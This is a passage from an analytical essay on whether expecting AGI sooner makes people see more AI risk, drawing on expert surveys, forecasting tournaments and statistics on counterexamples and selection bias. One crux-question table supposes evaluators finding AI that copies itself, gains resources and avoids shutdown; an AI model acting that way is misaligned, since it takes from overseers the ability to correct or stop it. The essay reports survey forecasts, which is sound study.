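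They still opposed emergency measures in 2026. The Berkman Klein Center's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) introduces an essay in which they describe the disadvantages of such measures and argue that governments should improve ordinary policymaking. PulseAugur's *AI governance debate*, an automatically generated summary, reports their view that AI's economic effects may come slowly while the risks from misuse can emerge rapidly. If that summary is accurate, they think slow adoption delays AI's benefits more than its use by criminals, who can use it without the reorganization a factory needs.

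### Marcus on danger from mediocre AI

Marcus expects AGI to come late but is still concerned about the risks of AI. He doubts that larger language models will lead to AGI, and he has offered large bets that it won't arrive early. He signed the March 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, and two months later he urged the US Senate to regulate AI.

He explained the combination in *AI risk ≠ AGI risk*, an essay he published the same month as the letter. He wrote that AI doesn't have to be superintelligent to cause serious trouble, and that he was more worried about mediocre, unreliable AI that people use everywhere. Criminals could use it for fraud and propaganda, and companies could connect it to systems it isn't fit to run. If AGI arrives later, these dangers last longer, because people spend more years depending on unreliable AI.

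He isn't a long-timeline pessimist as defined here, because he thinks people are too resourceful and too spread out for extinction to be likely. But his low p(doom) doesn't mean he isn't worried. A survey that asked only about "bad outcomes from AI" might put him with the pessimists, while one that asked only about extinction would put him with Ng.

### Field's survey of AI experts

Ordinary researchers may think differently from famous sceptics, who have had years to polish their arguments. Field emailed the survey behind his tool and agent clusters to 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. About 10% (111 people) answered. He defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).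 He based the statements on objections other researchers had raised in 42 earlier interviews.

People were almost evenly divided on the statement "AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about," with 42% agreeing and an average score of 2.98.

| Average agreement (1–5) | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about** | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
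| **Existing methods can produce AGI** | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| **Future AIs will be tools without their own goals** | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| **We can always turn off AIs that behave badly** | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| **Catastrophic risks are overstated** | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |

The safety researchers were the least likely group to call AGI too distant and the least likely to call the risks overstated, as we would expect if people's timelines shaped how much risk they see. But all their averages are multiples of one seventh, which suggests that only seven of them rated the statements. Most came from the fellowship programme that Field was attending, and people rarely become safety researchers unless they already think the problem matters.

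Industry respondents were slightly less inclined than academics to say that AGI was too far away, but more inclined to call the risks overstated and to think of future AI as a tool. The differences are small and the industry group probably had about 14 members, so this is only weak evidence that seeing AI as a tool matters more to scepticism about risk than believing AGI is far off.

Field found that agreement with the "too far away" statement was highly correlated with the other beliefs, but he doesn't use it to define the tool view, and people with that view tended to want AGI soon. Those who wanted it soon gave the statement about turning AI off an average of 3.4, while those who never wanted it gave 1.8. Someone who was unworried only because AGI was far away would have little reason to want it sooner, so many people with the tool view must have another reason not to worry.

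The correlation can't show which belief supports the other, because researchers could give Field the same answers for different reasons. One who thinks AGI is a century away may picture future AI as a better version of today's software, and so as a tool. Another may start out convinced that software can't have goals, conclude that AGI would need some unknown ingredient, and so expect it late. A third may distrust people who talk about AGI and reject everything they say about its date and its dangers.

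The wording "too far away to be worth worrying about" combines a claim about the date with a claim about whether to worry, which makes the two harder to separate. Someone who expects harmless AGI in 2030 should disagree because the date is close, and someone who expects deadly AGI in 2090 should disagree because it is still worth worrying about. Respondents may also have interpreted the statement loosely. 42% agreed with it and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, so at least 19% must have agreed with both if the same people rated both statements. *The Economics of p(doom)* treats Field's two clusters as camps with low and high risk estimates, which is a reasonable guess, but respondents rated their agreement with statements rather than giving probabilities.

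Field suspects that unfamiliarity explains much of the scepticism. Only 21% of respondents knew much about "instrumental convergence," the usual name for MIRI's argument about resources and shutdown. Respondents who knew the argument better were less likely to call the risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in that answer. The causation could run the other way, because people who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety.

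An experiment could separate these explanations, and Field's survey included a small one. He randomly gave each respondent one of four short passages, then asked for their views again. One came from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, which argues that AGI is only a few years away, and another was a *WIRED* article that didn't mention AGI. If the sceptics' other beliefs depended on AGI being far off, a convincing argument for early AGI should have weakened them. Respondents became slightly more worried overall, but Field couldn't show that any passage had a significant effect. Only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, so each passage had about 22 readers, who spent a few minutes on it. Some weren't convinced, including one who complained that extrapolating from computing power reminded him of Kurzweil.

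### What FRI's sceptics expect over a thousand years

FRI's 2023 adversarial collaboration between sceptics and concerned experts tested sceptics' reasons more directly. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the project, which recruited eleven people for each side. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were domain experts. The concerned participants were all domain experts, recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, or by others in effective altruism. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on it and the typical concerned participant 31. Participants looked for "cruxes," questions that would mostly be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds.

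Judging by their median forecasts, the two groups nearly agreed on how likely the wider set of bad outcomes was over a thousand years, but they expected those outcomes at different times.

| Bad outcome from AI | Concerned group | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| **Before 2100** | 35% | 7.6% |
| **2100–2200** | 3% | 12% |
| **2200–3023** | 1% | 20% |
| **At any time before 3023** | 40% | 30% |

The sceptics' probabilities for the three periods add up to more than 30% because Rosenberg and colleagues took the last row from a separate median, the sceptics' 70% chance that none of these things would happen. Even so, the sceptics placed most of the danger after 2100, while the concerned group placed nearly all of it before then.

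This supports AGI's distance as a reason for the sceptics' low estimates, but less than it first appears to, because the question changed in two ways. On existential catastrophe by 2100, the concerned group's estimate was 167 times the sceptics'. Widening the set of outcomes while keeping the same deadline reduced this to less than five times, and extending the deadline by nine centuries reduced it to 1.3 times. By ratio, then, most of the narrowing came from counting disasters that humanity would survive. In percentage points, only the later deadline narrowed the gap, which grew from 20 to 27 points when the outcomes widened and fell to 10 when the deadline moved. The sceptics did expect much of the trouble to come later, but a good deal of what they expected was misery or mass death rather than the end of humanity.

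Some sceptics said their view of the risk depended on the time frame. One, whom the report calls James, said his view would be "substantially different" if the question were about the 22nd, 23rd or 24th century. He thought AGI would take longer to arrive than others expected, would then take time to become misaligned, and would need a long time to kill everyone. Only the first of these is about when AGI arrives. Other sceptics said that AI might master 95% of mental tasks but still need people for the rest, just as self-driving cars had struggled with rare situations, or that it would need robots to gain power in the physical world.

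The sceptics' answers to the crux questions show more clearly what would change their estimates. Their initial median estimate of the risk of existential catastrophe by 2100 was about 0.1%.

| If this happened by 2030 | Sceptics' median risk by 2100 |
|---|---|
| **Corporate investment in AI fell to a quarter of its 2021 level or less** | 0.05% |
| **Countries enforced a pause in AI research of at least six months** | 0.09% |
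| **Evaluators found that AI could copy itself, gain resources and avoid shutdown** | 1% |
| **AIs killed large and growing numbers of people in two separate events** | 1.3% |

A slowdown on the scale of the first row would halve the sceptics' risk estimate, so dates do affect it. Evidence of dangerous behaviour would raise it about tenfold. Part of that increase may also reflect earlier expected dates, because such evidence would suggest that AI was advancing faster than the sceptics expected, as well as that people were controlling it badly. Even after the increase, their estimate would be far below the concerned group's 20%.

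Faster AI progress alone sometimes barely changed sceptics' estimates of the risk. A sceptic called Ash put the risk at 0.1%, and at 0.12% if an AI wrote and deployed better AI-writing software without being asked. Another, Flint, said one of the best arguments for his side was that AI lacks a major physical presence in people's lives. Yet he put the risk at 1.1% whether or not a robot could assemble a complicated model car from instructions by 2030, so the reasons participants give can have almost no effect on their estimates.

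Explosive economic growth is another rough proxy for early and powerful AI. The sceptics gave a 2% chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in some year by 2070, and the concerned group gave 43%. When asked how such growth would change the risk of catastrophe, five sceptics said it would raise it, two said it would lower it and four said it would make no difference. The two who said lower thought that AI could produce so much only if people had it under control. So six of the eleven would not be more worried if they learned that AI had transformed the economy by 2070.

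The sceptics gave reasons for seeing low risk that have nothing to do with AGI being late. They described possible futures in which AI stays a tool, AI is powerful but well controlled, or people gradually merge with it. They also gave a 20.4% chance that people would develop powerful AI by 2100 but not use it widely, compared with the concerned group's 4%.

The question about when AI would displace humans as the main force in the world may also have been unclear. In a comment on the FRI team's summary, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt asked whether displacement would include people choosing to follow AI advisers that serve their interests, or slowly turning themselves into machines. He roughly shared the concerned group's estimates, except that he put extinction at perhaps a fifth as likely as extremely bad outcomes in general.

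### Sceptics who brought their dates forward

Some people who had thought AGI was far away did become worried when they began to expect it sooner. Geoffrey Hinton told the *New York Times* in May 2023 that he had thought AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years off or more, but no longer thought so. Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of deep learning, wrote that year that he had expected human-level AI in decades or centuries and now thought it could come in five to twenty years. Both began campaigning on the danger. Douglas Hofstadter, who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach* and supervised Mitchell's doctorate, said in 2023 that he had once imagined AGI was perhaps hundreds of years away, and that the speed of progress now terrified him.

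These three are good evidence that someone can be calm about AI risk because they think AGI is far off. But their timelines weren't the only thing that changed. Hinton had also decided that digital minds might be a better kind of intelligence than biological ones, because thousands of copies can share what each one learns. That is a reason both to expect superhuman AI sooner and to fear it more whenever it comes.

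LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, told Lex Fridman in March 2024 that human-level AI would take at least a decade and probably much more. By October he was saying "several years if not a decade," but he dismissed the threat as firmly as before. Andreessen went further in 2026, saying that AI was already as smart as a person, and he stayed just as hopeful. Neither man saw a nearer date as a reason to worry, because both had always argued that AI wouldn't want to hurt anyone.

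Marcus moved the other way. In July 2025 he wrote that his p(doom) had risen, though it was still low, and he blamed Musk's recklessness with Grok, xAI's chatbot. His estimate rose because his opinion of Musk had changed, not because he had decided that AGI was close.

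## How common the two unexpected combinations are in surveys

Hinton, LeCun and Marcus are prominent partly because their views are striking, so we can infer little from them about how often other people expect AGI soon but are optimistic, or expect it late but are pessimistic. To count such people, researchers have to ask the same respondents for a date and a risk estimate, then compare each person's two answers. Researchers often ask both questions but rarely publish the comparison.

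### Fifty-nine leaders in AI safety

In a February 2026 survey, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a private meeting for people who lead work on AI risk and similar threats, questioned attendees, 59 of whom agreed to share their answers. The survey defined AGI as AI that could do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people. The median respondent gave AGI a 50% chance of existing by 2033 and put the risk of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 at 25%.

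The correlation between date and risk was −0.25. A correlation of −1 would mean that risk estimates fell in a perfectly straight line as dates got later, and 0 would mean no such trend. People who expected AGI sooner tended to see more risk, as the timeline-driven account predicts, but the tendency was weak. Dates accounted for about 6% of the variation in risk estimates (the square of −0.25). The standard deviation of the risk estimates, a measure of their spread around the average, was 24 percentage points, and it would still be about 23 among people who gave the same date.

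The correlation is also uncertain because it comes from only 59 people. If they were a random sample of a larger group, the 95% confidence interval for that group's correlation would run from about −0.48 to +0.01, so dates might account for anywhere from none to nearly a quarter of the variation.

A large change in someone's date could still make a large difference to their risk estimate, despite the weak correlation, because the dates in the survey varied little. All of them fell between 2027 and 2045, and half between 2031 and 2036. Judging from those figures, their standard deviation was roughly four years, which implies that each extra year went with a risk estimate about 1.5 points lower. A straight line with that slope would take the average risk from 34% for AGI in 2034 to about 4% for AGI in 2054. That projection is unreliable, since it runs nine years past the latest answer and the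 slope could easily be zero. If a wider group had dates twice as spread out, with the same slope and the same scatter around the line, the correlation would be −0.46 and dates would account for 21% of the variation in risk estimates.

The respondents were also unusual, because someone who expects AGI in 2090 and sees little danger in it has no reason to lead an AI safety organisation. The survey therefore missed the long-timeline sceptics who best fit the idea that timelines drive views of risk, and including them would probably have strengthened the correlation. One critic objected that the organisers had invited people with similar views and given them memos to read first. An organiser replied that many had probably answered before reading the memos.

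The risk question's 2100 deadline must have had only a small arithmetic effect, because even the latest AGI date was 55 years earlier. If the correlation is real, most of it probably comes from beliefs about how dangerous AGI would be. However, the question didn't mention AI, and one respondent was thinking mainly of nuclear war after a collapse of civilization. Another put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they thought might not make the future bad.

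The published figures show that this group includes short-timeline optimists, if a risk of up to 25% counts as moderate. Of the 59 respondents, 43 gave AGI at least a 50% chance by 2035, and at least 30 put the risk at 25% or less. Those numbers add up to 73, 14 more than the number of respondents, so at least 14 people must have been in both groups. If dates and risk estimates were unrelated, we would expect about 22 people in both.

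There were no long-timeline pessimists, because nobody gave a date more than twenty years away. The nine respondents who put the risk at 70% or more all expected AGI by 2045. The combination people associate with early MIRI had disappeared from this group, which fits Bensinger's comments about dates in 2022.

Respondents who expected AGI by 2032 also leaned towards spending more on preventing a takeover by misaligned AI, while those with later dates leaned clearly towards spending less. The question was about where extra effort should go, so the second group didn't necessarily consider a takeover unlikely. They may have thought it was a serious danger but that other dangers were more neglected.

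### AI Impacts' survey of 2,778 researchers

Safety leaders are a tiny part of the field. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports a broader survey from October 2023, in which AI Impacts questioned 2,778 researchers who had published in six leading journals and conferences. AI Impacts asked them about HLMI, which here means that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast gave a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047.

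Like Müller and Bostrom a decade earlier, Grace and colleagues asked researchers to assume that HLMI would exist and to divide 100% probability among five long-run outcomes. The median probability of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, was 5%, and 68% of respondents thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones.

Net optimists can still see a lot of danger. In the survey, 48% of them gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. Suppose a researcher gives 40% to an extremely good outcome, 25% to a good one, 10% to a neutral one, 5% to a bad one and 20% to an extremely bad one. Good outcomes total 65% and bad ones 25%, so the researcher is a net optimist who sees a 20% chance of something like extinction. Amodei's estimate of 10–25% would also make him a net optimist if he thinks most of the remaining outcomes are good.

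Grace and colleagues reported the answers about dates and outcomes separately, and neither the paper nor its appendices cross-tabulate them. But they released the anonymized data, so other researchers could do so.

### What separate totals can prove

Even without that table, we can use the totals to work out the minimum number of people who held both views. Half the respondents gave a date earlier than the median, and 68% were net optimists. Because 50% and 68% add up to 118%, at least 18% must have been in both groups. The table shows three ways 100 researchers could produce the same totals.

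| | Earlier half, net optimists | Earlier half, others | Later half, net optimists | Later half, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Earlier dates go with pessimism as far as possible** | 18 | 32 | 50 | 0 |
| **Dates and optimism are unrelated** | 34 | 16 | 34 | 16 |
| **Earlier dates go with optimism as far as possible** | 50 | 0 | 18 | 32 |

We can't tell from the totals which row is closest to the truth. But even in the first row, where every researcher with a later date is an optimist, 18 of the 50 with earlier dates are optimists too. So it must be fairly common for AI researchers to expect AGI early and still be optimistic, however strong the link between dates and risk is.

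This calculation assumes that the same people answered both questions, but 2,704 researchers answered the question about outcomes and 1,714 gave usable dates for HLMI. Most of the others were instead asked when every occupation could be automated. AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so the percentages should be about the same in both groups. Still, the 18% is an estimate and could be off by a few points.

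A more serious limitation is that respondents in the earlier half didn't necessarily expect HLMI soon. The combined forecast was 2047, 24 years away at the time, so someone who expected HLMI in 2040 could be in the earlier half. A short-timeline optimist, as defined here, would have needed a date of about 2033 or earlier.

Overlap is also no longer guaranteed if we count only the optimists who thought catastrophe unlikely. Of the net optimists, 52% gave extremely bad outcomes less than a 5% chance, and this group made up about 35% of the sample. Another group, the people with earlier dates, made up 50%. The two percentages add up to only 85%, so the groups need not overlap, and the share with both views could be anywhere from zero to 35%.

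The same is true of late dates and high risk. Thirty-eight percent of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 10% chance. Adding the half who gave later dates brings the total to only 88%, so the overlap could be anything from zero to 38% of respondents. If we lower the threshold to a 5% chance, the first group grows to 58%, and at least 8% of respondents must be in both groups. But few people would call someone a pessimist for giving a 5% chance, and some of these researchers' dates were probably less than twenty years away.

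### Groups and years with earlier dates

The 2023 survey's closest comparison of expected dates and outcomes is a breakdown by where respondents studied. Those whose first degree was from Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else. They also gave a median of 10% for AI causing human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, compared with 5% among those who had studied in North America or Europe. This fits the view that expecting AGI sooner leads people to see more risk.

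On the question about the five outcomes, however, the median for an extremely bad outcome was 5% in every region, and researchers educated in Asia gave extremely good outcomes 15%, compared with 10% elsewhere. These researchers, who expected earlier dates, were therefore more hopeful than others on this question, though more worried on another. Researchers from different regions also differ in many ways besides their dates, so comparing regions can't show how an individual's expected date affects their risk estimate.

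Another approach is to check whether risk estimates rose as expected AGI dates moved closer. AI Impacts ran the survey again in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) gives figures from the 1,580 researchers in the analysis.

| | 50% chance of HLMI | Median risk of extinction or similar disempowerment |
|---|---|---|
| **2022** | 2060 | 5% |
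| **2023** | 2047 | 5% |
| **December 2024** | 2042 | 10% |

The biggest change in dates came between 2022 and 2023, when the forecast moved 13 years closer. Over the same period, the median risk estimate stayed the same, and the average estimated chance of an extremely bad outcome from HLMI fell from 14% to 9%. If dates were the main influence on risk estimates, worry should have increased most then.

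In the next wave, expected dates moved another five years closer and the median risk doubled, which seems to fit the timeline-driven account better. But people tend to answer in round numbers, so the median can jump from 5% to 10% when only a few of them change their minds. Across all three versions of the extinction question, the share of researchers who gave at least a 10% chance rose from about 47% in 2023 to 51% in 2024, which was enough to move the median from 5% to 10%.

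The respondents were also largely different people each time, and a lot changed between the surveys besides the expected dates. ChatGPT and widely publicized letters about AI risk came out between the first two, which makes the fall in the average even more surprising. Repeated surveys of this kind can show whether two averages moved together, but not whether the researchers who came to expect AGI sooner were the ones who became more worried.

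One question in the 2023 survey dealt more directly with the effect of a change of date. Researchers chose the speed of AI progress over the next five years that would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, assuming that any change in speed affected every project equally. Of these researchers, 35% chose slower progress, 27% the current speed and 39% faster progress. If most researchers thought extra time made AI much safer, we would expect more of them to choose slower progress. But a researcher might prefer faster progress because they want cures for diseases sooner, even if they think it adds some danger, so the answers don't isolate the effect on risk.

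### How the wording decides which claim is tested

A correlation between dates and risk means different things depending on the risk question. Ana and Ben, the imaginary forecasters who disagreed only about dates, would give the same answer to a question that assumes HLMI will exist, but Ana's answer would be nearly twice Ben's if the question were about the risk by 2100.

The assumption removes the arithmetic effect, so any remaining link between people's dates and their answers must come from something else, such as belief in the preparation claim. A 2100 deadline keeps the effect, so it will tend to produce a link even among people who think the date doesn't affect how dangerous AI is.

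AI Impacts tested part of this by randomly giving respondents one of three questions about extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. According to Katja Grace's *FAQ* on the survey, the first version asked about future AI advances in general, the second asked about humans being unable to control advanced AI, and the third repeated the first but added "within the next 100 years".

| 2023 version | Median | Gave at least 10% |
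|---|---|---|
| **AI advances, no deadline** | 5% | 47% |
| **Loss of control, no deadline** | 10% | 51% |
| **AI advances, within 100 years** | 5% | 41% |

The deadline lowered the share of people giving at least 10% by six points, which is probably not due to chance. The effect is small, as we would expect, because most of the combined forecast for HLMI falls well within a hundred years. A deadline of 2036 would have had a much larger effect.

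The question in the second row got a higher median than the first, even though it is narrower. This is odd because losing control of AI is only one way that AI could cause a catastrophe, so it can't be more likely than an AI catastrophe of any kind. Naming a particular danger may have made it easier to imagine. A survey that used the second question would count more pessimists than one that used the first, even if people's beliefs were the same.

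The wording of the date question matters even more. Half the researchers gave the number of years until HLMI had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being possible. The other half gave its chance of being possible within 10, 20 and 40 years. The 50% date was 17 years away under the first wording and 34 years away under the second. By the definitions used here, the typical researcher would therefore have a long timeline only under the second wording.

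The gap was even wider when AI Impacts asked about jobs. Researchers gave a 50% chance that every occupation could be automated by 2116, compared with 2047 for every task, although a machine that could do every task should be able to do every job. In the December 2024 survey, the dates were 2098 and 2042. Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap. They note that the question about all occupations came after questions about particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, which might have made people think harder about the obstacles.

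So a researcher might look like a long-timeline pessimist when asked about jobs and a short-timeline pessimist when asked about tasks. If asked about risk by 2100, someone who expects full automation in 2116 would be considering only the less likely scenarios in which it arrives early, while someone who expects HLMI in 2047 would be considering most of the scenarios they have in mind.

### Criticism of AI Impacts' survey and Grace's reply

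Several researchers think the survey exaggerates the danger. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part. He thought many of them came from an "AI-doomer" perspective, and he objected to having to assume that HLMI would be built, which not every AI researcher takes for granted. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part but regretted it because the survey's questions about extinction didn't specify how AI would cause it.

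Dietterich is right that an answer based on this assumption is only a conditional risk, and a headline presenting it as the total risk would mislead readers. But the assumption helps test whether timelines influence beliefs about danger, although it requires people who think HLMI is impossible to describe the effects of something they can't seriously imagine.

Margaret Mitchell, the chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, thought busy senior researchers would ignore the invitation, as she did, and that people keen to be heard would accept. She also pointed out that AI Impacts hadn't invited authors from the main conferences on AI ethics. Other critics noted that some of AI Impacts' funding came from effective altruist organisations that worry about AI.

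Grace replied that the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress" and that AI Impacts paid people $50 to take part, so those who weren't worried had a reason to answer too. About 95% of those who started the survey finished it. She calculated that the true median would still have been 5% even if everyone who dropped out or skipped the extinction question had been among the least worried. The median was also 5% among people who had given little or no thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines, so committed worriers can't have produced that figure.

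This defence of the 5% median is convincing. Mitchell was right that senior people answered less often, since researchers with at least 1,000 citations were only 69% as likely to take part as the average person invited. But 59% of the highly cited researchers who responded gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance, compared with 58% of all respondents. Grace accepts that nobody knows exactly what respondents were picturing. Some may have meant permanent disempowerment or another terrible outcome rather than extinction. She also acknowledges that experts' forecasts are inconsistent when questions are worded differently.

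Her defence is less helpful for counting short-timeline optimists. Portfolio notes that the December 2024 sample probably had too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the conferences AI Impacts draws on. If many employees, like Amodei, expect AGI early but see moderate risk, the survey would miss some of the clearest short-timeline optimists.

Researchers seem much less concerned about existential risk when a survey asks an open-ended question about their worries. RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a survey in which only about 3% raised existential risk, although more worried about controlling or aligning advanced AI. This doesn't contradict AI Impacts' results. A researcher can put extinction at 5% and still name misinformation as their biggest worry, because misinformation is already here. But counting pessimists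 by what people mention first would find hardly any, regardless of when they expected AGI.

### A small poll in October 2026

The news outlet Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers between 1 and 9 October 2026. It defined AGI as a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it wasn't trained for. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 22.3% thought AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five years. In total, 66% thought AGI already existed or would within five years, and 48.5% of all respondents expected AI's long-run effect on humanity to be fairly or very good.

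By the same method as before, at least 15 of the 103 must have held both views. This bound fits short-timeline optimism better than the one from AI Impacts' survey, because everyone in the first group expected AGI within five years or thought it was already here. But someone can expect a good overall effect and still see a serious risk. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that more than four in ten of the same researchers saw at least a 10% chance of a catastrophe caused by AI this century, and some of them may have expected a good outcome on balance.

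The poll is weak evidence about researchers in general. With 103 people, each percentage could be off by about ten points even if Cybernews had chosen them at random, and the published accounts leave out how it found them and how many refused. The poll included people who had contributed only to preprints, papers that other researchers haven't yet reviewed. It took place a few weeks after Coxon's resignation and Amodei's call for a slowdown, when AI risk was constantly in the news.

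Its definition of AGI is also a problem, because respondents who thought AGI already existed may, like Andreessen, have been optimistic about today's systems rather than about superintelligence. Only 5.9% thought superintelligence already existed, and 12.7% thought it was more than 25 years away. Grouping people by when they expected superintelligence would therefore move some from the short-timeline group to the long-timeline group, though their beliefs would be the same.

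### Following the same people over time

FRI is better placed to make the missing comparison. It asks experts, experienced forecasters and members of the public for numerical predictions about AI, and checks their accuracy as events happen. Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek account of a Bloomberg article, reports that in late spring 2026 FRI asked for the probability of an AI-caused catastrophe that kills at least 10% of the world's population.

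Comparing each panel member's risk estimate with their date for AGI would show how many people combined early dates with low risk, or late dates with high risk. Asking both questions again each year would be more informative. If members who moved their dates earlier also raised their risk estimates, while those who kept their dates did not, that would support the timeline-driven account much more strongly than the correlation among the safety leaders does. FRI would also need to ask for the conditional risk, to keep the arithmetic effect out of the result.

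## What individual counterexamples can show about a general link

Until somebody publishes that comparison, people will keep arguing about timelines and risk by naming famous individuals. One person says that expecting AGI soon makes people pessimistic, and another replies, "What about Amodei?" One sincere exception refutes the claim that everyone who expects AGI soon sees a high risk. But it is only weak evidence against the claim that such people tend to see a higher risk, because a tendency allows for exceptions. For example, the heights of fathers and sons have a correlation of about 0.5, yet some short men have tall sons.

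The timeline-driven account describes a tendency. To judge what the cases of Amodei or the early MIRI writers show about it, we need to know how many exceptions to expect from a tendency of a given strength.

### How many exceptions a real link leaves

Suppose we split a group at its median date and again at its median risk estimate. People fit the pattern if they are in the earlier half on dates and the higher half on risk, or in the later half and the lower half. Everyone else is an exception. If dates and risk estimates are jointly normal (roughly, each follows a bell curve and any link between them is a straight line), the share of exceptions is

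1/2 − arcsin(r)/π,

where r is the strength of the correlation, ignoring its sign, and the angle is in radians.

The formula comes from plotting each person as a point, with dates on one axis and risk on the other. The points form an oval cloud, which we can stretch until it is round, so that equal angles from the centre contain equal shares of people. Stretching tilts the two median lines, which were at right angles, and leaves the exceptions in the two narrower wedges between them. Each wedge has an angle of 90° − arcsin(r). At r = 0.5 that is 60°, so the two wedges cover 120° of the 360° and contain a third of the people.

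| Strength of link (r) | Variation in risk estimates that dates account for | Share of people who are exceptions | How far one random exception favours "no link" |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 0% | 50% | 1 to 1 |
| **0.25** | 6% | 42% | 1.2 to 1 |
| **0.5** | 25% | 33% | 1.5 to 1 |
| **0.75** | 56% | 23% | 2.2 to 1 |
| **0.9** | 81% | 14% | 3.5 to 1 |

Among the safety leaders at the 2026 summit, the correlation between expecting AGI sooner and seeing more risk was 0.25. With that correlation, we should expect about 25 exceptions in a group of 59. Even a correlation of 0.75, which would be remarkably strong for two opinions about the future, would make nearly one person in four an exception.

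Real risk estimates don't follow a bell curve. A few very high answers pulled the safety leaders' average up to 34%, while their median was 25%. This skew is less of a problem for a split at the median, which depends only on the order of the answers. The formula still works if we can turn both sets of answers into bell curves by stretching the scales, though r is then the correlation after the stretching. The formula could be badly wrong if the link has a different shape, for example if dates affect risk estimates only among people who expect AGI within ten years.

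### How little one exception weighs

The last column of the table divides the share of exceptions under no link by the share under a link of the given strength. For r = 0.25 this is 50% divided by 42%, or about 1.2. Suppose someone thinks that no link and a link of 0.25 are equally likely. After meeting one exception drawn at random, they should raise their confidence in no link from 50% to about 54%. If the next person they met fitted the pattern, their confidence should fall almost to 50% again.

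Larger random samples provide stronger evidence, but the improvement is slow. If exactly 50 out of 100 people were exceptions, that would favour no correlation over a correlation of 0.25 by only about 3.7 to 1.

These ratios assume that nobody went looking for the exception. Suppose instead that a writer searches through twenty people for one who breaks the pattern. The search is almost certain to succeed if there is no link, and it still succeeds about 95% of the time with a link of 0.9. Finding an exception therefore favours no link over an extremely strong one by only about 1.05 to 1. People who argue by naming Amodei or Yudkowsky have usually done such a search, even if they didn't notice.

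A defender of such examples could fairly object that these people are extreme cases, not marginal ones who fall just on the wrong side of a median. Under the same assumptions, a randomly drawn person whose date is two standard deviations earlier than average and whose risk estimate is two standard deviations lower would be evidence for no link over a link of 0.25 by about 3.7 to 1, and over a link of 0.5 by about 47 to 1. But these figures depend heavily on assuming a bell curve, under which extreme combinations are almost impossible. Risk estimates run from LeCun's near-zero to Yampolskiy's 99%, so such combinations are probably more common than that. A search for examples is also more likely to turn up extreme cases than a random draw is.

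### Why the famous cases are unusual ones

The lab leaders and the early MIRI writers are self-selected groups. To found a company that builds AGI, a person usually has to think that AGI is close enough to be worth the money and that the risk is tolerable. Someone who expected AGI in 2090 would see no business in it, and someone who put the risk at 80% would usually refuse to build it. People who worked on AI safety in 2005, when AGI seemed distant, had to think the risk was serious, because someone who thought AGI was fifty years off and fairly safe had little reason to work on it.

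Epidemiologists have long studied this problem. They call a variable influenced by two others a "collider". When researchers look only at people with one value of it, the relation between the other two can change. *Clarifying the causes of consistent and inconsistent findings in genetics* describes a university that admits students with high academic ability, high sporting ability or both. Among its students, the good athletes will tend to be weaker academically, even if the two abilities are unrelated among applicants, because the university turned away everyone who lacked both.

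Munafò, Tilling and colleagues (2017) argue in *Collider scope* that a selected sample can distort links between variables as well as averages. Researchers readily accept the problem with averages but, the paper points out, often assume that links are unaffected. *Relationship between collider bias and interactions on the log-additive scale* notes that when two things really are associated, restricting the sample in this way changes how strong the association looks.

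A hypothetical group of 1,000 people who think about AI illustrates how large the effect could be. Four in five fit a strong link between dates and risk, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.8. One in five of the exceptions becomes famous by founding a lab or starting work on safety early, compared with only one in a hundred of the rest.

| | People | Share who become famous | Famous people |
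|---|---|---|---|
| **Early date, high risk** | 400 | 1% | 4 |
| **Early date, low risk** | 100 | 20% | 20 |
| **Late date, high risk** | 100 | 20% | 20 |
| **Late date, low risk** | 400 | 1% | 4 |

Of the 48 famous people, 40 are exceptions. Anyone who knew only the famous ones would conclude that expecting AGI soon makes people calmer, but in this population the opposite is true.

If there were no link, each of the four groups would contain 250 people. At the same rates of fame, about 95% of the famous people would be exceptions, compared with 83% when the link is strong. Meeting a famous exception therefore favours no link by only about 1.14 to 1. Drawing an exception at random from the whole population would favour no link by 50% to 20%, or 2.5 to 1. Both well-known groups would exist in either case, so their existence is very little evidence about the link.

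The rates in this example are invented, and they are too lopsided, because many people are well known for views that fit the pattern, including Kokotajlo and Hubinger among the worried and Ng among the calm. But much weaker selection can still mislead. If exceptions were only four times as likely as other people to become famous, half the famous people would be exceptions, and the strong link would not show up among them.

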